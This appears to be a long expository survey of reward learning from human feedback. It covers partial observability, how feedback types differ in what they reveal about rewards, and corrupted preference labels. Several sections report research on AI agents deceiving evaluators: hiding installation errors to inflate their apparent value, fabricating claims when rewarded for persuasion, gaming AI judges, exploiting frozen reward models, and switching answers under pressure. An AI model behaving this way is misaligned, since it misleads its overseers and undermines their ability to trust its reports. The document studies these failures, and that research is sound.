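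Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons that follow the regret model identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. They also collected choices from people watching a simulated delivery vehicle. The regret model predicted those choices better than the usual model and led to better driving. But it assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is doubtful in tasks beyond their expertise.

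They also show that a person who never makes mistakes can be less informative than one who does. Suppose the robot can take a safe option worth 0, or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. When comparing these outcomes, an error-free person prefers winning to the safe option, and the safe option to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so her answers don't show whether to take the gamble. If she instead made mistakes as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, their frequency would reveal the size of the prize, but they could be very rare. With β = 1, she would choose the safe option over a prize of 9 about once in 8,100 comparisons, and over a prize of 11 about once in 60,000.

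These limits matter more for agents that take many steps and decide when to finish than for a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, since the chatbot's runs all have the same length.

### The hand that only seemed to grasp

If a person sees everything relevant, compares whole runs of equal length and chooses as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every run up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy. That guarantee fails if she misses something important.

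OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same research, explains how the robot hand mentioned earlier fooled its viewers. The robot placed its hand between the camera and the object, and viewers could not judge depth from the video. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

This could have happened even if nobody preferred the fake grasp to a real one. If the two look the same, people choose each half the time, and the reward model gives them equal reward. The agent then gets no extra reward for learning the real grasp, which is harder. The white lines helped because the researchers had noticed the trick and knew what the viewers were missing. A designer who doesn't know what viewers are missing can't choose the right cue.

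### Rewarding what looks good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The agent produces a sequence of states, and the person sees only some observations of it. From these she forms a belief, which is a probability for each sequence that might have produced them. Her preferences then follow the Bradley-Terry model, applied to the returns she expects given her beliefs instead of the true returns.

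A standard learner assumes that the person comparing the sequences saw everything that happened in them. It therefore learns the apparent return, which is how good each sequence looks to that person, and the agent maximises that.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant is supposed to install two programs while the user reads a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the log does not mention the second program, the user can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the failure.

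Some invented numbers show how this goes wrong. Let a successful installation be worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −7 because it is harder to repair, and not trying 0. Half of all attempts succeed. The user's suspicion is the probability she gives to a hidden failure when the log is silent:

| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value at 10% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
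|---|---|---|---|
| Does not try | 0 | −0.7 | −6.3 |
| Tries, with errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries, with errors hidden | −0.5 | 2.65 | −0.15 |

If the user is trusting, hiding errors looks like the best policy, although it is the worst. With these numbers, the honest attempt looks better only if her suspicion exceeds about 71 per cent.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The agent makes people overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best policy, and looks better as a result. The definition does not require an intent to deceive.

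They also describe *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up true value to show people how well it is doing. In their example, the NumPy library installs silently when all goes well. A user who doubts that silence means success gives more favorable feedback when the assistant prints a detailed log, even though she would rather not read one. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole advisor meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

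Their central theorem covers cases where the same events always produce the same observations. If the policy that looks best is not truly best, and no truly best policy looks best, then the agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. For any policy,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy but a lower true value, so it must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate or both. In the table, hiding errors from a trusting user has a true value 1 point lower than the honest attempt, but an overestimate of 3.15.

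The result also applies to DPO, so leaving out the separate reward model does not avoid the problem. The problem would disappear if the person knew exactly how the agent tends to behave and reasoned perfectly, because she could then judge the policy correctly on average without watching. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

A learner that knew what the person believed could interpret her choices correctly. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated users in four versions of the installation examples. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the user's beliefs found it in three of the four. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the data were not enough to determine the right answer.

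The ambiguity arises because some events look identical. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant hid errors. If the user thinks the two cases equally likely, the learner can infer only the average of their values from her choices. An average of 6 fits a value of 6 for each, but it also fits 0 for the case where the assistant hid nothing and 12 for the case where it hid errors. A learner that inferred the second pair of values would hide errors even with a perfect model of the user. The NumPy example has no such ambiguity. Lang and colleagues prove that, without this ambiguity, a small error in the learner's model of the user's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns.

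No one holds a probability for every possible sequence of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of a few features. In one example, a person evaluates code by its security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Her feedback is the sum of how much she likes each feature, weighted by how strongly she believes it is present.

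Suppose a valid program is worth 4 to her and a security hole is worth −7. She gives one valid program a score of 4 because she overlooks the hole in it. If she overlooks every hole, her feedback doesn't depend on them, so a learner could just as well conclude that holes are worth +7. But if she notices the hole in another valid program and scores it −3, a learner that knows which hole she saw can work out that holes are worth −7 and correct the first score from 4 to −3. As in the shower example, the learner gets the missing information from a different situation where the view is clear.

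But the learner has to know what she noticed. Lang and Forré show that the learner does not need an exact model of her beliefs if a broader model can represent them and the data leave no ambiguity. They propose building this broader model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but have not tested this. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that belief models specified by hand do not carry over to the open-ended tasks that AI agents now do. They instead train a second model to look for deception in the full record of what the agent did.

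Another option is to let the person see more before she judges. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators of a shopping assistant give feedback after a simulation has shown whether the product met the customer's needs. Their answers then depend less on their own predictions, which the assistant could have influenced. The method helps less if the simulation is inaccurate.

### How often training produces convincing wrong answers

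*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested how often models act on an incentive to mislead. On programming problems and questions about long stories, it compared how often answers were correct with how often human evaluators thought they were. It concluded that training had made models more convincing without making them more accurate.

That evidence is weaker than it first appeared. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined the code and found that the program cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model did not see the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but had no way to check it.

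Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with a newer model, full stories and some other corrections. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy barely improved, though it no longer fell while the reward rose. The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary chatbot training. The repeat suggests that a model gains much less from bluffing when both it and its evaluator have the evidence. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain models on the programming task, and they don't dispute that human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

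Results from other experiments are consistent with the original paper. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent. Misleading language also increased. On political questions, for example, weasel words rose by about 9.8 per cent and empty rhetoric by about 6.1 per cent.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) studied a more extreme case, in which the reward was for persuasion itself. A model played the prosecutor in historical London trials, with a fixed list of evidence, and earned reward for moving another model, the juror, toward a conviction. Against a stubborn juror, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Honest methods such as logical argument also moved the juror, but fabrication was rewarded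 in the same way.

Some of these false claims were probably not deliberate, since the prosecutor became worse at recognising them as training went on, even when the researchers asked about them outside the game. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable methods with penalties for unacceptable ones. Ordinary chatbot training doesn't reward persuasion so directly, and the jurors here were models, so these figures don't measure how often chatbots mislead people.

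### Would numbers or demonstrations do better?

Scores are no better than comparisons when the evaluator's view is limited. Lang and Forré model the overlooked security hole with numerical feedback, and they also have a version for choices. A person who can't see the gap between the hand and the object would give the fake grasp a high score for the same reason she would choose it over a clumsy miss.

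Recent experiments with AI judges, which score answers one at a time, show similar failures:

- In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a model earned 1 for an answer that the judge accepted, 0 for one that it rejected and 0.5 for admitting that it did not know. One judge accepted 70 to 80 per cent of answers, many of them wrong. Guessing therefore paid better than honesty, and the models learned to answer everything.
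- In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed to have met the rubric when the derivation it was supposed to give was missing. The judge could still award high scores. Scores fell when the researchers told it to ignore such claims and quote supporting text.
- In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to make its evaluator answer "Yes" to questions about wrong solutions. Accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for just 1 per cent of the problems prevented the collapse.

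With demonstrations, by contrast, the agent gains nothing at that stage by making its own work look good, because the owner is showing her own behaviour. But her limited view still affects what she does. If she never sees the dirt behind the sofa, she never cleans it up, and a robot that assumes she knows about it will infer that she doesn't mind it. Once the robot plans for itself, it may sweep more dirt there.

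A robot that only copies her would not find that shortcut, but it also could not do much better than she does. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combines demonstrations with comparisons partly for this reason.

Lang and colleagues note that demonstrations fit into the same wider theory as comparisons, but they prove no results about demonstrations. There also seems to be no experiment in which demonstrators and evaluators had the same limited view. In such an experiment with the robot hand, the demonstrator might well do better, because she would discover her mistake when she tried to lift the object and it stayed on the table. An evaluator could discover the mistake too if the clip included the attempted lift.

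## Comparing and combining the types of feedback

Even accurate feedback of one type doesn't fully determine the true reward. A designer who knows what information each type leaves out can choose one whose missing information doesn't matter for the task, or combine types that provide what the others lack.

### When feedback is sufficient for a task

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a source of feedback as a function f that turns a reward function R into data, and they assume that the data are unlimited. Reward functions that produce the same data form a group, because no amount of the data can separate them. A task is also a function, g, which turns a reward function into whatever the designer needs, such as a best policy. The source is sufficient for the task if, for every pair of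 reward functions,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The learner may then settle on the wrong member of the right group without doing any harm, since every member gives the same answer.

In the house with the faulty shower, suppose the robot knows that its sensor always reads 1 in the shower and works everywhere else, and that rewards come in steps of 0.2. Six reward functions fit the readings, one for each value the shower could have. If the task is to find the best room, the readings are not sufficient, because the kitchen is best under four of the functions, tied with the shower under one and worse than the shower under the last. If the robot has to stay dry, the readings are sufficient, because the kitchen is the best remaining room under all six. One reliable report about the shower, received in the kitchen, would distinguish between the six functions and make the data sufficient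 for both tasks.

### What unlimited data leave open

The most common gap is potential shaping, described earlier, in which payments and charges set by a function Φ of the state cancel over time. With γ at 0.9, let Φ be 10 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. Entering the kitchen then earns an extra 9, each further step there costs 1, and leaving costs 10:

| Run | Extra reward, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|
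| Starts in the hall, enters the kitchen, stays | 9 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … | 0 |
| Starts in the hall, enters the kitchen, leaves at the next step | 9 − 0.9 × 10 | 0 |
| Starts in the kitchen, stays | −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … | −10 |
| Starts in the kitchen, leaves at once | −10 | −10 |

The total depends only on where the run starts, which nobody can choose. The owner's best actions therefore stay the same, and no demonstration can reveal the addition, but comparisons can. For example, she might compare a one-step clip of the robot walking from the hall into the kitchen with one of it staying in the hall. The true rewards differ by 0.2, so she picks the kitchen clip about 73 per cent of the time (with β = 5). Under the shaped reward, the difference would be 9.2 and she would pick it almost every time.

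Skalse and colleagues work out such gaps for many types of data:

| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| Noisy behaviour (Boltzmann model) | Potential shaping, and changes that keep the average reward of every action the same |
| Exact scores for whole runs | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 in all starting states, and rewards for moves that no run can reach |
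| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping with the same Φ in all starting states, and rewards for moves that no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for impossible moves |
| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for impossible moves, the scale of the rewards and, in some environments, much more than their scale |

Noisy comparisons of clips do best partly because the theorem allows clips of different lengths, including an empty clip. Comparing a single step with an empty clip shows whether the step gains or loses a point, which comparing clips of equal length can't show.

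Error-free comparisons do worse than noisy ones because they reveal the order of the options but not the size of the gaps between them, as Knox and colleagues' gamble illustrated. A person who never errs can make up for this by comparing gambles instead of single outcomes. With unlimited comparisons between gambles over whole runs, what remains unknown about the reward no longer affects which policy is best.

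Most of the gaps in the table are harmless if the robot only has to find the best policy in the environment where it learned. Error-free comparisons without gambles are the main exception. But all these results assume that people produce data exactly as the learner expects. A fault that the designer hasn't built into f, such as an unsuspected short circuit, can lead the learner to the wrong group.

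### One demonstration or many comparisons

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, also conclude that comparisons can reveal the most. They study *machine teaching*, in which a teacher who knows the true reward picks feedback that will convey it. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance to the goal or contact with lava, so the learner only has to find the weights w. The teacher makes no mistakes. Each piece of feedback then amounts to one or more statements of the form

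w · (F(better run) − F(worse run)) ≥ 0,

where F adds up a run's features over time, with later ones discounted. The types differ in which pairs of runs they can cover:

- A comparison can cover any two runs.
- A demonstration covers a best run and all other runs from the same starting state.
- A correction covers two runs from the same starting state, one of them an improvement on the other.
- An emergency stop covers a run and the same run cut short.

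Comparisons can supply every statement that the other types supply, so exhaustive comparisons can't leave more weights possible than another type does. To prove that they leave strictly fewer, the paper assumes that at least one true ordering doesn't follow from the other type's statements, which makes the theorem nearly true by definition. The theorem still shows that comparisons rule out more weights because they can cover more situations, and not because of their format, since all four types have been reduced to the same format.

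Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, seem to say the opposite. They point out that an answer to a comparison carries at most one bit of information, while a demonstration usually carries much more, though less precisely. Stanford AI Lab described comparisons as "comparatively more accurate but less informative" in a blog post on an earlier version of the work.

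Both claims hold in the five-room house. Suppose the owner never errs and the robot wants to rank the rooms, with no ties. There are 120 possible rankings:

| What the robot has seen | Rankings left | Does it know the best room? |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 60 | No |
| One walk from the shower to the kitchen | 24 | Yes |
| Walks to the kitchen from every other room | 24 | Yes |
| Three well-chosen comparisons | 15 | Not necessarily |
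| All ten comparisons | 1 | Yes |

One walk shows that the owner prefers the kitchen to each of the four other rooms, so a single walk is more informative than any single comparison. Further walks add nothing, because the owner always ends up in the kitchen, but further comparisons keep narrowing down the possible rankings. Bıyık and colleagues consider the value of the next answer, while Larian and colleagues consider what is still unknown after every possible answer has been collected.

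Whether the robot needs to know only the best room or more of the ranking depends on the task. Three comparisons leave fewer possible rankings than one walk, but they may still leave two candidates for the best room. If someone locks the kitchen, though, the robot needs to know the second-best room, which the walks don't show.

Larian and colleagues also tested small amounts of feedback in a simple grid world. With budgets of one to twenty randomly chosen queries, demonstrations always left the smallest range of possible weights, though comparisons came close at 15 to 20 queries. The teacher in this test was also error-free, so the test does not show how the lower accuracy of real demonstrations would affect the result. Inaccurate demonstrations are a serious problem with robots. Stanford AI Lab describes an experienced robot operator whose joystick demonstration was choppy and never quite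 brought the arm to its goal.

### Treating every type as a choice

To combine types, a learner needs a common way to interpret them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each piece of feedback as a choice. The learner has to know the *choice set*, which is everything the person could have done instead, and the *grounding*, which translates each option into robot behaviour that a reward function can score:

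| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Every possible run | The run itself |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | The run so far followed by standing still, or the whole planned run |
| Praise or punishment | Praising or punishing | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |
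| Spoken or written instruction | Every sentence she might have used | All runs that fit the sentence, equally likely |

The Boltzmann model then gives the probability of each choice. With r for the reward function and ψ for the grounding,

P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. If the grounding covers several runs, the formula uses their average reward.

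The entry for praise is relevant to reward numbers because experiments have found that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. A +1 for a mediocre attempt may only mean that the owner expected worse, so a learner that adds up such numbers as if they were rewards would misinterpret her feedback.

#### Combining a walk with a comparison

If each piece of feedback is independent of the others once the reward is fixed, the learner can multiply their probabilities. Take the robot that thinks its shower is nine times as likely to be wonderful (worth 1) as to have a broken sensor (worth 0). It sees its owner walk from the shower to the kitchen. Later she compares a clip of the robot in the kitchen with a clip of it in the shower, and picks the kitchen. With β = 5 for both:

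| | If the shower is wonderful | If the sensor is broken |
|---|---|---|
| She walks to the kitchen | 23.4% | 63.6% |
| She picks the kitchen clip | 26.9% | 98.2% |
| Both | 6.3% | 62.5% |

Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.063 = 0.057 for the wonderful shower and 0.1 × 0.625 = 0.063 for the broken sensor. The probability of a broken sensor is therefore 0.063/(0.057 + 0.063), or about 52 per cent, up from 10 per cent at the start and 23 per cent after the walk alone.

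Each type of feedback can have its own β. If the owner had to steer a robot by joystick to demonstrate the walk, the designer might set β at 1 for the demonstration and leave it at 5 for the comparison. The walk would then favour the broken sensor by only 1.2 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1, and the final probability would be 33 per cent.

One type of feedback can also provide information that another lacks. The walk to the kitchen can't show whether the study or the bedroom is better. If one room is worth 0.4 and the other 0.2, a single comparison of the two shifts the odds on which is better by 2.7 to 1.

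The independence assumption is the weak point when data may be corrupt. Suppose the owner has read the robot's log and believes the shower is worth 1. She stays in the shower, which favours the wonderful shower by about 55 to 1, and later picks the shower clip, which favours it by about 41 to 1. The robot multiplies these and gets odds of about 2,200 to 1 from one mistaken belief. Collecting a second type of feedback doesn't protect the robot from an error that affects both types.

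#### Written instructions

Language covers more situations than most feedback, since the owner can mention the shower in any room. How much the robot should learn from her words depends on what else it assumes she could have said. "Stay out of the shower" is consistent with going to any of four rooms, whose average reward is 0.5. If her only other option was "go into the shower", which is worth 1 or 0, the sentence favours the hypothesis that the sensor is broken by about 12 to 1. If she could also have said "go to the kitchen", the ratio falls to 3.2 to 1, because an owner who thought the shower worthless would probably have named the kitchen.

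Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong choice set can make the inferred reward worse. But considering what other feedback the person could have given also prevents some silly readings. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still, but if its owner had wanted that, she would have told it to do nothing. The type of feedback can also be informative. If she switches the robot off when she could have corrected its course, a correction probably would not have saved the run.

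### Learning in more than one place

A robot often has to use its learned reward somewhere new. Suppose a swinging door is equally likely to lead to the kitchen or the shower. The true reward for going through it is 0.8 if it leads to the kitchen and 0 if it leads to the shower, an average of 0.4. A false reward that swaps these values has the same average, so the owner would use the door equally often under either reward. If someone then repairs the door so that it always leads to the shower, going through it is worth 0, but the false reward assigns it 0.8.

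Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action's results differ between the old environment and the new one, demonstrations in the old one may put no limit on the reward the learner expects from that action in the new one. The proof requires that rewards can depend on where a move ends as well as on the starting state and action. Comparisons would expose the false reward in this example, because the owner could see one clip that ends in the kitchen and another that ends in the shower.

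Sometimes no type of feedback can help until the environment changes. If a robot has to start every walk through a house by crossing the same rug, no feedback from that house can show whether the owner minds it walking on rugs. A single demonstration might show this in a house where some walks avoid the rug. Larian and colleagues prove that feedback from a second environment can rule out false rewards that unlimited feedback from the first cannot, provided the second environment allows differences between runs that the first does not.

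They turned this into a teaching method that first chooses informative environments and then chooses feedback within them. They tested it on two families of 50 small grid worlds, holding out ten from each. In the simpler family, the learned reward caused no loss of true reward in the held-out worlds, whichever type of feedback the teacher used. Rewards learned from the same number of randomly chosen queries always caused some loss.

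In the other family, which contained lava, random emergency stops worked better than random comparisons, although comparisons are in theory the stronger type of feedback. The stops mostly came just before the robot entered the lava, where the reward changes most. Two randomly chosen runs rarely differed in how much lava they touched, so the comparisons were often uninformative.

Combining types of feedback in one environment can also help. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together narrow down the reward more than either alone, as long as each can distinguish some rewards that the other can't. But they also observe that most sources leave similar ambiguities within one environment, and they suggest collecting data in several. Adding an environment may therefore narrow down the reward more than adding a type of feedback.

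### What the experiments tested

Experiments that compare or combine types have mostly measured how fast an agent learns or how well it scores:

| Work | Source of the feedback | Errors in the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | Simulation | None |
| Larian and colleagues | Simulation | None |
| Bıyık and colleagues | Simulation and small groups of people | Simulated slips and real people's mistakes |
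| *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* | Mostly simulation, some contractors | Random wrong labels and contractors' mistakes |
| Metz and colleagues | Simulation | Random noise |

None of them planted an error that depended on the agent's situation, like the one in the shower.

#### Demonstrations first

Jeon and colleagues let a program choose between asking for a demonstration and asking for a comparison, whichever it expected to rule out more possible rewards. In simulated grid worlds, demonstrations were the better choice early on and comparisons were better later. Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations first gives at least as much information as collecting them last, if the robot has the right model of the demonstrator. A demonstration carries the same information whenever it arrives, but a robot that has already seen it can choose better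 questions.

In simulations, one demonstration and ten comparisons brought the learner as close to the true reward as 30 comparisons alone for a car, 35 for a lunar lander and 20 for a robot arm. With the arm, which is hard to control, three demonstrations gave worse results than one. The demonstrations were poor, and adding more made the learner more confident in the wrong reward.

Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They rated the robot trained with both types of feedback as better at the task. In several cases, the robot trained only on demonstrations had learned to avoid an obstacle so strongly that it didn't try to reach the goal in a new layout. This is evidence that comparisons can correct the effects of clumsy demonstrations. But the participants could see what the robot did in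 the clips, so the study doesn't show what happens when both types of feedback share a blind spot.

Careful choice of questions also reduced mistakes. Asking whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour splits the possible speeds neatly in half, but nobody can tell the options apart. Bıyık and colleagues score a question by

information = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's own uncertainty.

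If the robot assigns the two answers equal probability, the first term is one bit. For the merging question, the person is nearly as uncertain as the robot, so the answer would give the robot almost no information. Simulated users made fewer wrong choices on questions selected this way than on questions selected by an older method, which could rate two identical clips as an ideal question. Real users also found the new method's questions easier.

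#### Nine Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) was an early test of training neural networks on both demonstrations and preferences. Agents first imitated recordings of an expert game tester. They then trained with a reward model that had learned from between 1,133 and 6,800 comparisons, mostly made by a program that knew the game's score. These agents outperformed pure imitation in at least seven of nine games and played better than humans in two.

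In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress because random exploration rarely reached anything worth comparing. Demonstrations took the agents to those parts of the game, so the comparisons could cover a wider range of situations. In Enduro, where the expert played poorly, the demonstrations held the agent back.

The researchers also took the reward models from their most successful runs, stopped updating them and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes, and the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. When comparisons continued during training, the score dropped only temporarily, because the judge could mark down exploits as they appeared. This experiment tests robustness to errors in the reward model, but correcting those errors depends on a judge who can recognise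 an exploit. The judge here was a program that could always do so because it knew the game score.

Contractors also judged some clips and mislabelled 5 to 10 per cent of them. Random errors at that rate did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors' consistent habits caused other problems. They marked down deaths in Montezuma's Revenge, which the game does not penalise, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball for an easy hit after the restart.

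#### Six types in ten environments

Metz and colleagues compared ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and descriptive preferences. A description gives a number to a group of similar situations, and a descriptive preference says which of two groups is better. They simulated 10,000 pieces of feedback per type in each of ten environments, which included walking robots, a robot arm and driving tasks.

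Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, and demonstrations were best for a swimming robot. Other types matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. Descriptions also held up better than ratings and comparisons when the researchers added noise. However, the simulation calculated each description by averaging the true reward over a group of situations, which would be hard for a person to do.

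The match between a learned reward and the true one did not reliably predict how well an agent trained on the learned reward would perform. In one walking task, a reward learned from demonstrations matched the true reward poorly but produced a nearly expert agent. One possible reason is potential shaping, which can change the reward at every step and still favour the same behaviour. A designer who checks a reward model only by its match with known rewards could therefore reject a good one.

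Metz and colleagues then averaged the predictions of all six reward models. In one environment the combination did as well as the best single type of feedback, and in another it did no better than the average type. They also tried giving more weight to types whose own models agreed with one another. That makes sense for random noise, which tends to make models disagree, but it could do harm when the fault is consistent. If every rating of the shower is 1, models trained on those ratings will all predict a high reward for the shower, and the ratings will get more weight.

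## Training a reward model when some of the data is wrong

A designer with 10,000 preference comparisons can expect some to be wrong, but usually doesn't know how many or which ones. Training a reward model on all of them may do little harm, or it may teach the model the opposite of what people want. The outcome depends more on the pattern of the errors than on their number, as with automatic checkers.

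### Random flips and shared errors

Suppose a fault reverses each of the owner's answers with probability ε, whatever she is comparing. If she would pick an option with probability p, that option wins in the recorded data with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

As long as ε is below one half, the option she prefers still wins more than half the time. With β = 5 and 20 per cent of answers flipped, the kitchen beats the hall 64 per cent of the time instead of 73, and beats the shower 79 per cent of the time instead of 98. A reward model fitted as if no answers were flipped would put the kitchen 0.11 above the hall and 0.26 above the shower, when the true gaps are 0.2 and 0.8. The order is still correct, but the larger gap shrinks more.

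A designer who knows ε can correct for this much as for noisy reward numbers, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that does so. The amount of extra data needed is also similar. Detecting a weak preference takes roughly 2.8 times as many comparisons at 20 per cent flips as with no flips, and 25 times as many at 40 per cent. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6 per cent of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions. The scaling trend found with clean labels persisted, although the theory predicts it only for larger numbers of comparisons.

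When more than half of the labels are wrong, adding more data makes the model more likely to learn the wrong order. This can happen with human labels. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels for two datasets from a simulated robot hand contradicted the benchmark's reward 60 and 55 per cent of the time. Some labellers may have valued things that the benchmark's reward leaves out. But if the contradictions were spread evenly across the comparisons, a model trained on the labels would learn the reverse of the benchmark's ranking.

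Asking several people about each comparison helps if they make mistakes independently. If five raters each err 20 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong on about 6 per cent of comparisons. If all five err on the same comparisons, the majority is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the same as a single rater. Suppose instead that each rater still errs 20 per cent of the time, but everyone gets the same 10 per cent of comparisons wrong and the remaining mistakes are independent. The majority of five raters is then wrong about 11 per cent of the time, and the majority of a thousand would still be wrong 10 per cent of the time.

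### People and models that accept a swapped choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when a program records the opposite of what they chose. The study adapted an experiment on *choice blindness*, in which people fail to notice that someone has replaced the option they picked. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why it was better.

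The 50 people failed to report 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them reported none of their four. In 21 per cent of cases, the person's explanation praised something found only in the swapped answer. One person had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the "specific and accurate information" in an answer that called Lucifer a planet. In another 34.5 per cent, the explanation matched the answer the person had originally chosen, so they retained some memory of the choice even though they didn't object to the swap.

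The result suggests that a software fault that reversed labels could go on for a long time without the raters complaining. It does not mean that 91 per cent of labels are wrong, because the swap came after the choice. The switch was also harder to spot than it would be with both answers on the screen, because the page showed only one.

Wu also tested 15 language models as judges. After a model had chosen an answer and explained why, the experimenter told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 per cent. The models resisted partly by rereading their own explanations. When they had given a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent, although six models still caught nearly every error.

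Models switched answers far more often under open pressure. When the experimenter correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, but called the other much better and suggested reconsidering, the median model switched 91.4 per cent of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Why accuracy hides the damage

Wu then trained reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of about 160,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, after swapping a random share of the labels. The *reward margin* is the average amount by which a model scores the preferred answer above the rejected one. It halved when 16.3 per cent of the labels were wrong for DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters, and at 32.6 per cent for Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, fell much more slowly.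 For DeBERTa:

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Correlation between an answer's length and its score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

When 50 per cent of the labels are wrong, they contain no information and the model's scores all bunch near zero, which lowers their ordinary correlation with answer length. The rank correlation is 0.39, so the model was still sorting answers partly by length.

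Accuracy doesn't show this because it counts only which answer scores higher. Scoring the kitchen 0.11 above the hall counts the same as scoring it 0.2 above. Changes in opposite directions also cancel out. With 10 per cent of labels swapped, the model's verdict changed on 11.3 per cent of test pairs, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, because about six in every 100 verdicts went from right to wrong and five went from wrong to right. Retraining on clean data would probably change some verdicts too.

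Random flips shrink every gap without changing the order, so a smaller margin does harm only when something else, such as a bias toward long answers, is large enough to outweigh what remains. Wu tested the practical effect by having each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scoring the picks with the model trained on unswapped labels. The improvement over a random pick shrank as corruption rose and vanished at 50 per cent. Yet every corrupted model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so to a developer watching those scores, the answers would have seemed to be steadily improving.

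The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping them on the 30 per cent with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Pairs with small margins are also where the language models most readily accepted a choice they hadn't made.

### Treating wrong labels as outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, proposed an early method for finding wrong labels while training on them. It gives each comparison its own offset δ, which can explain away a surprising answer:

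P(recorded choice) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(chosen) − R(rejected) + δ))).

Training minimises −log P + λ|δ|, summed over the comparisons. The penalty λ makes offsets costly, so the method uses them only where the reward model fits badly. For a given reward model, the best offset is

δ = max(0, log(1/λ − 1) − (R(chosen) − R(rejected))).

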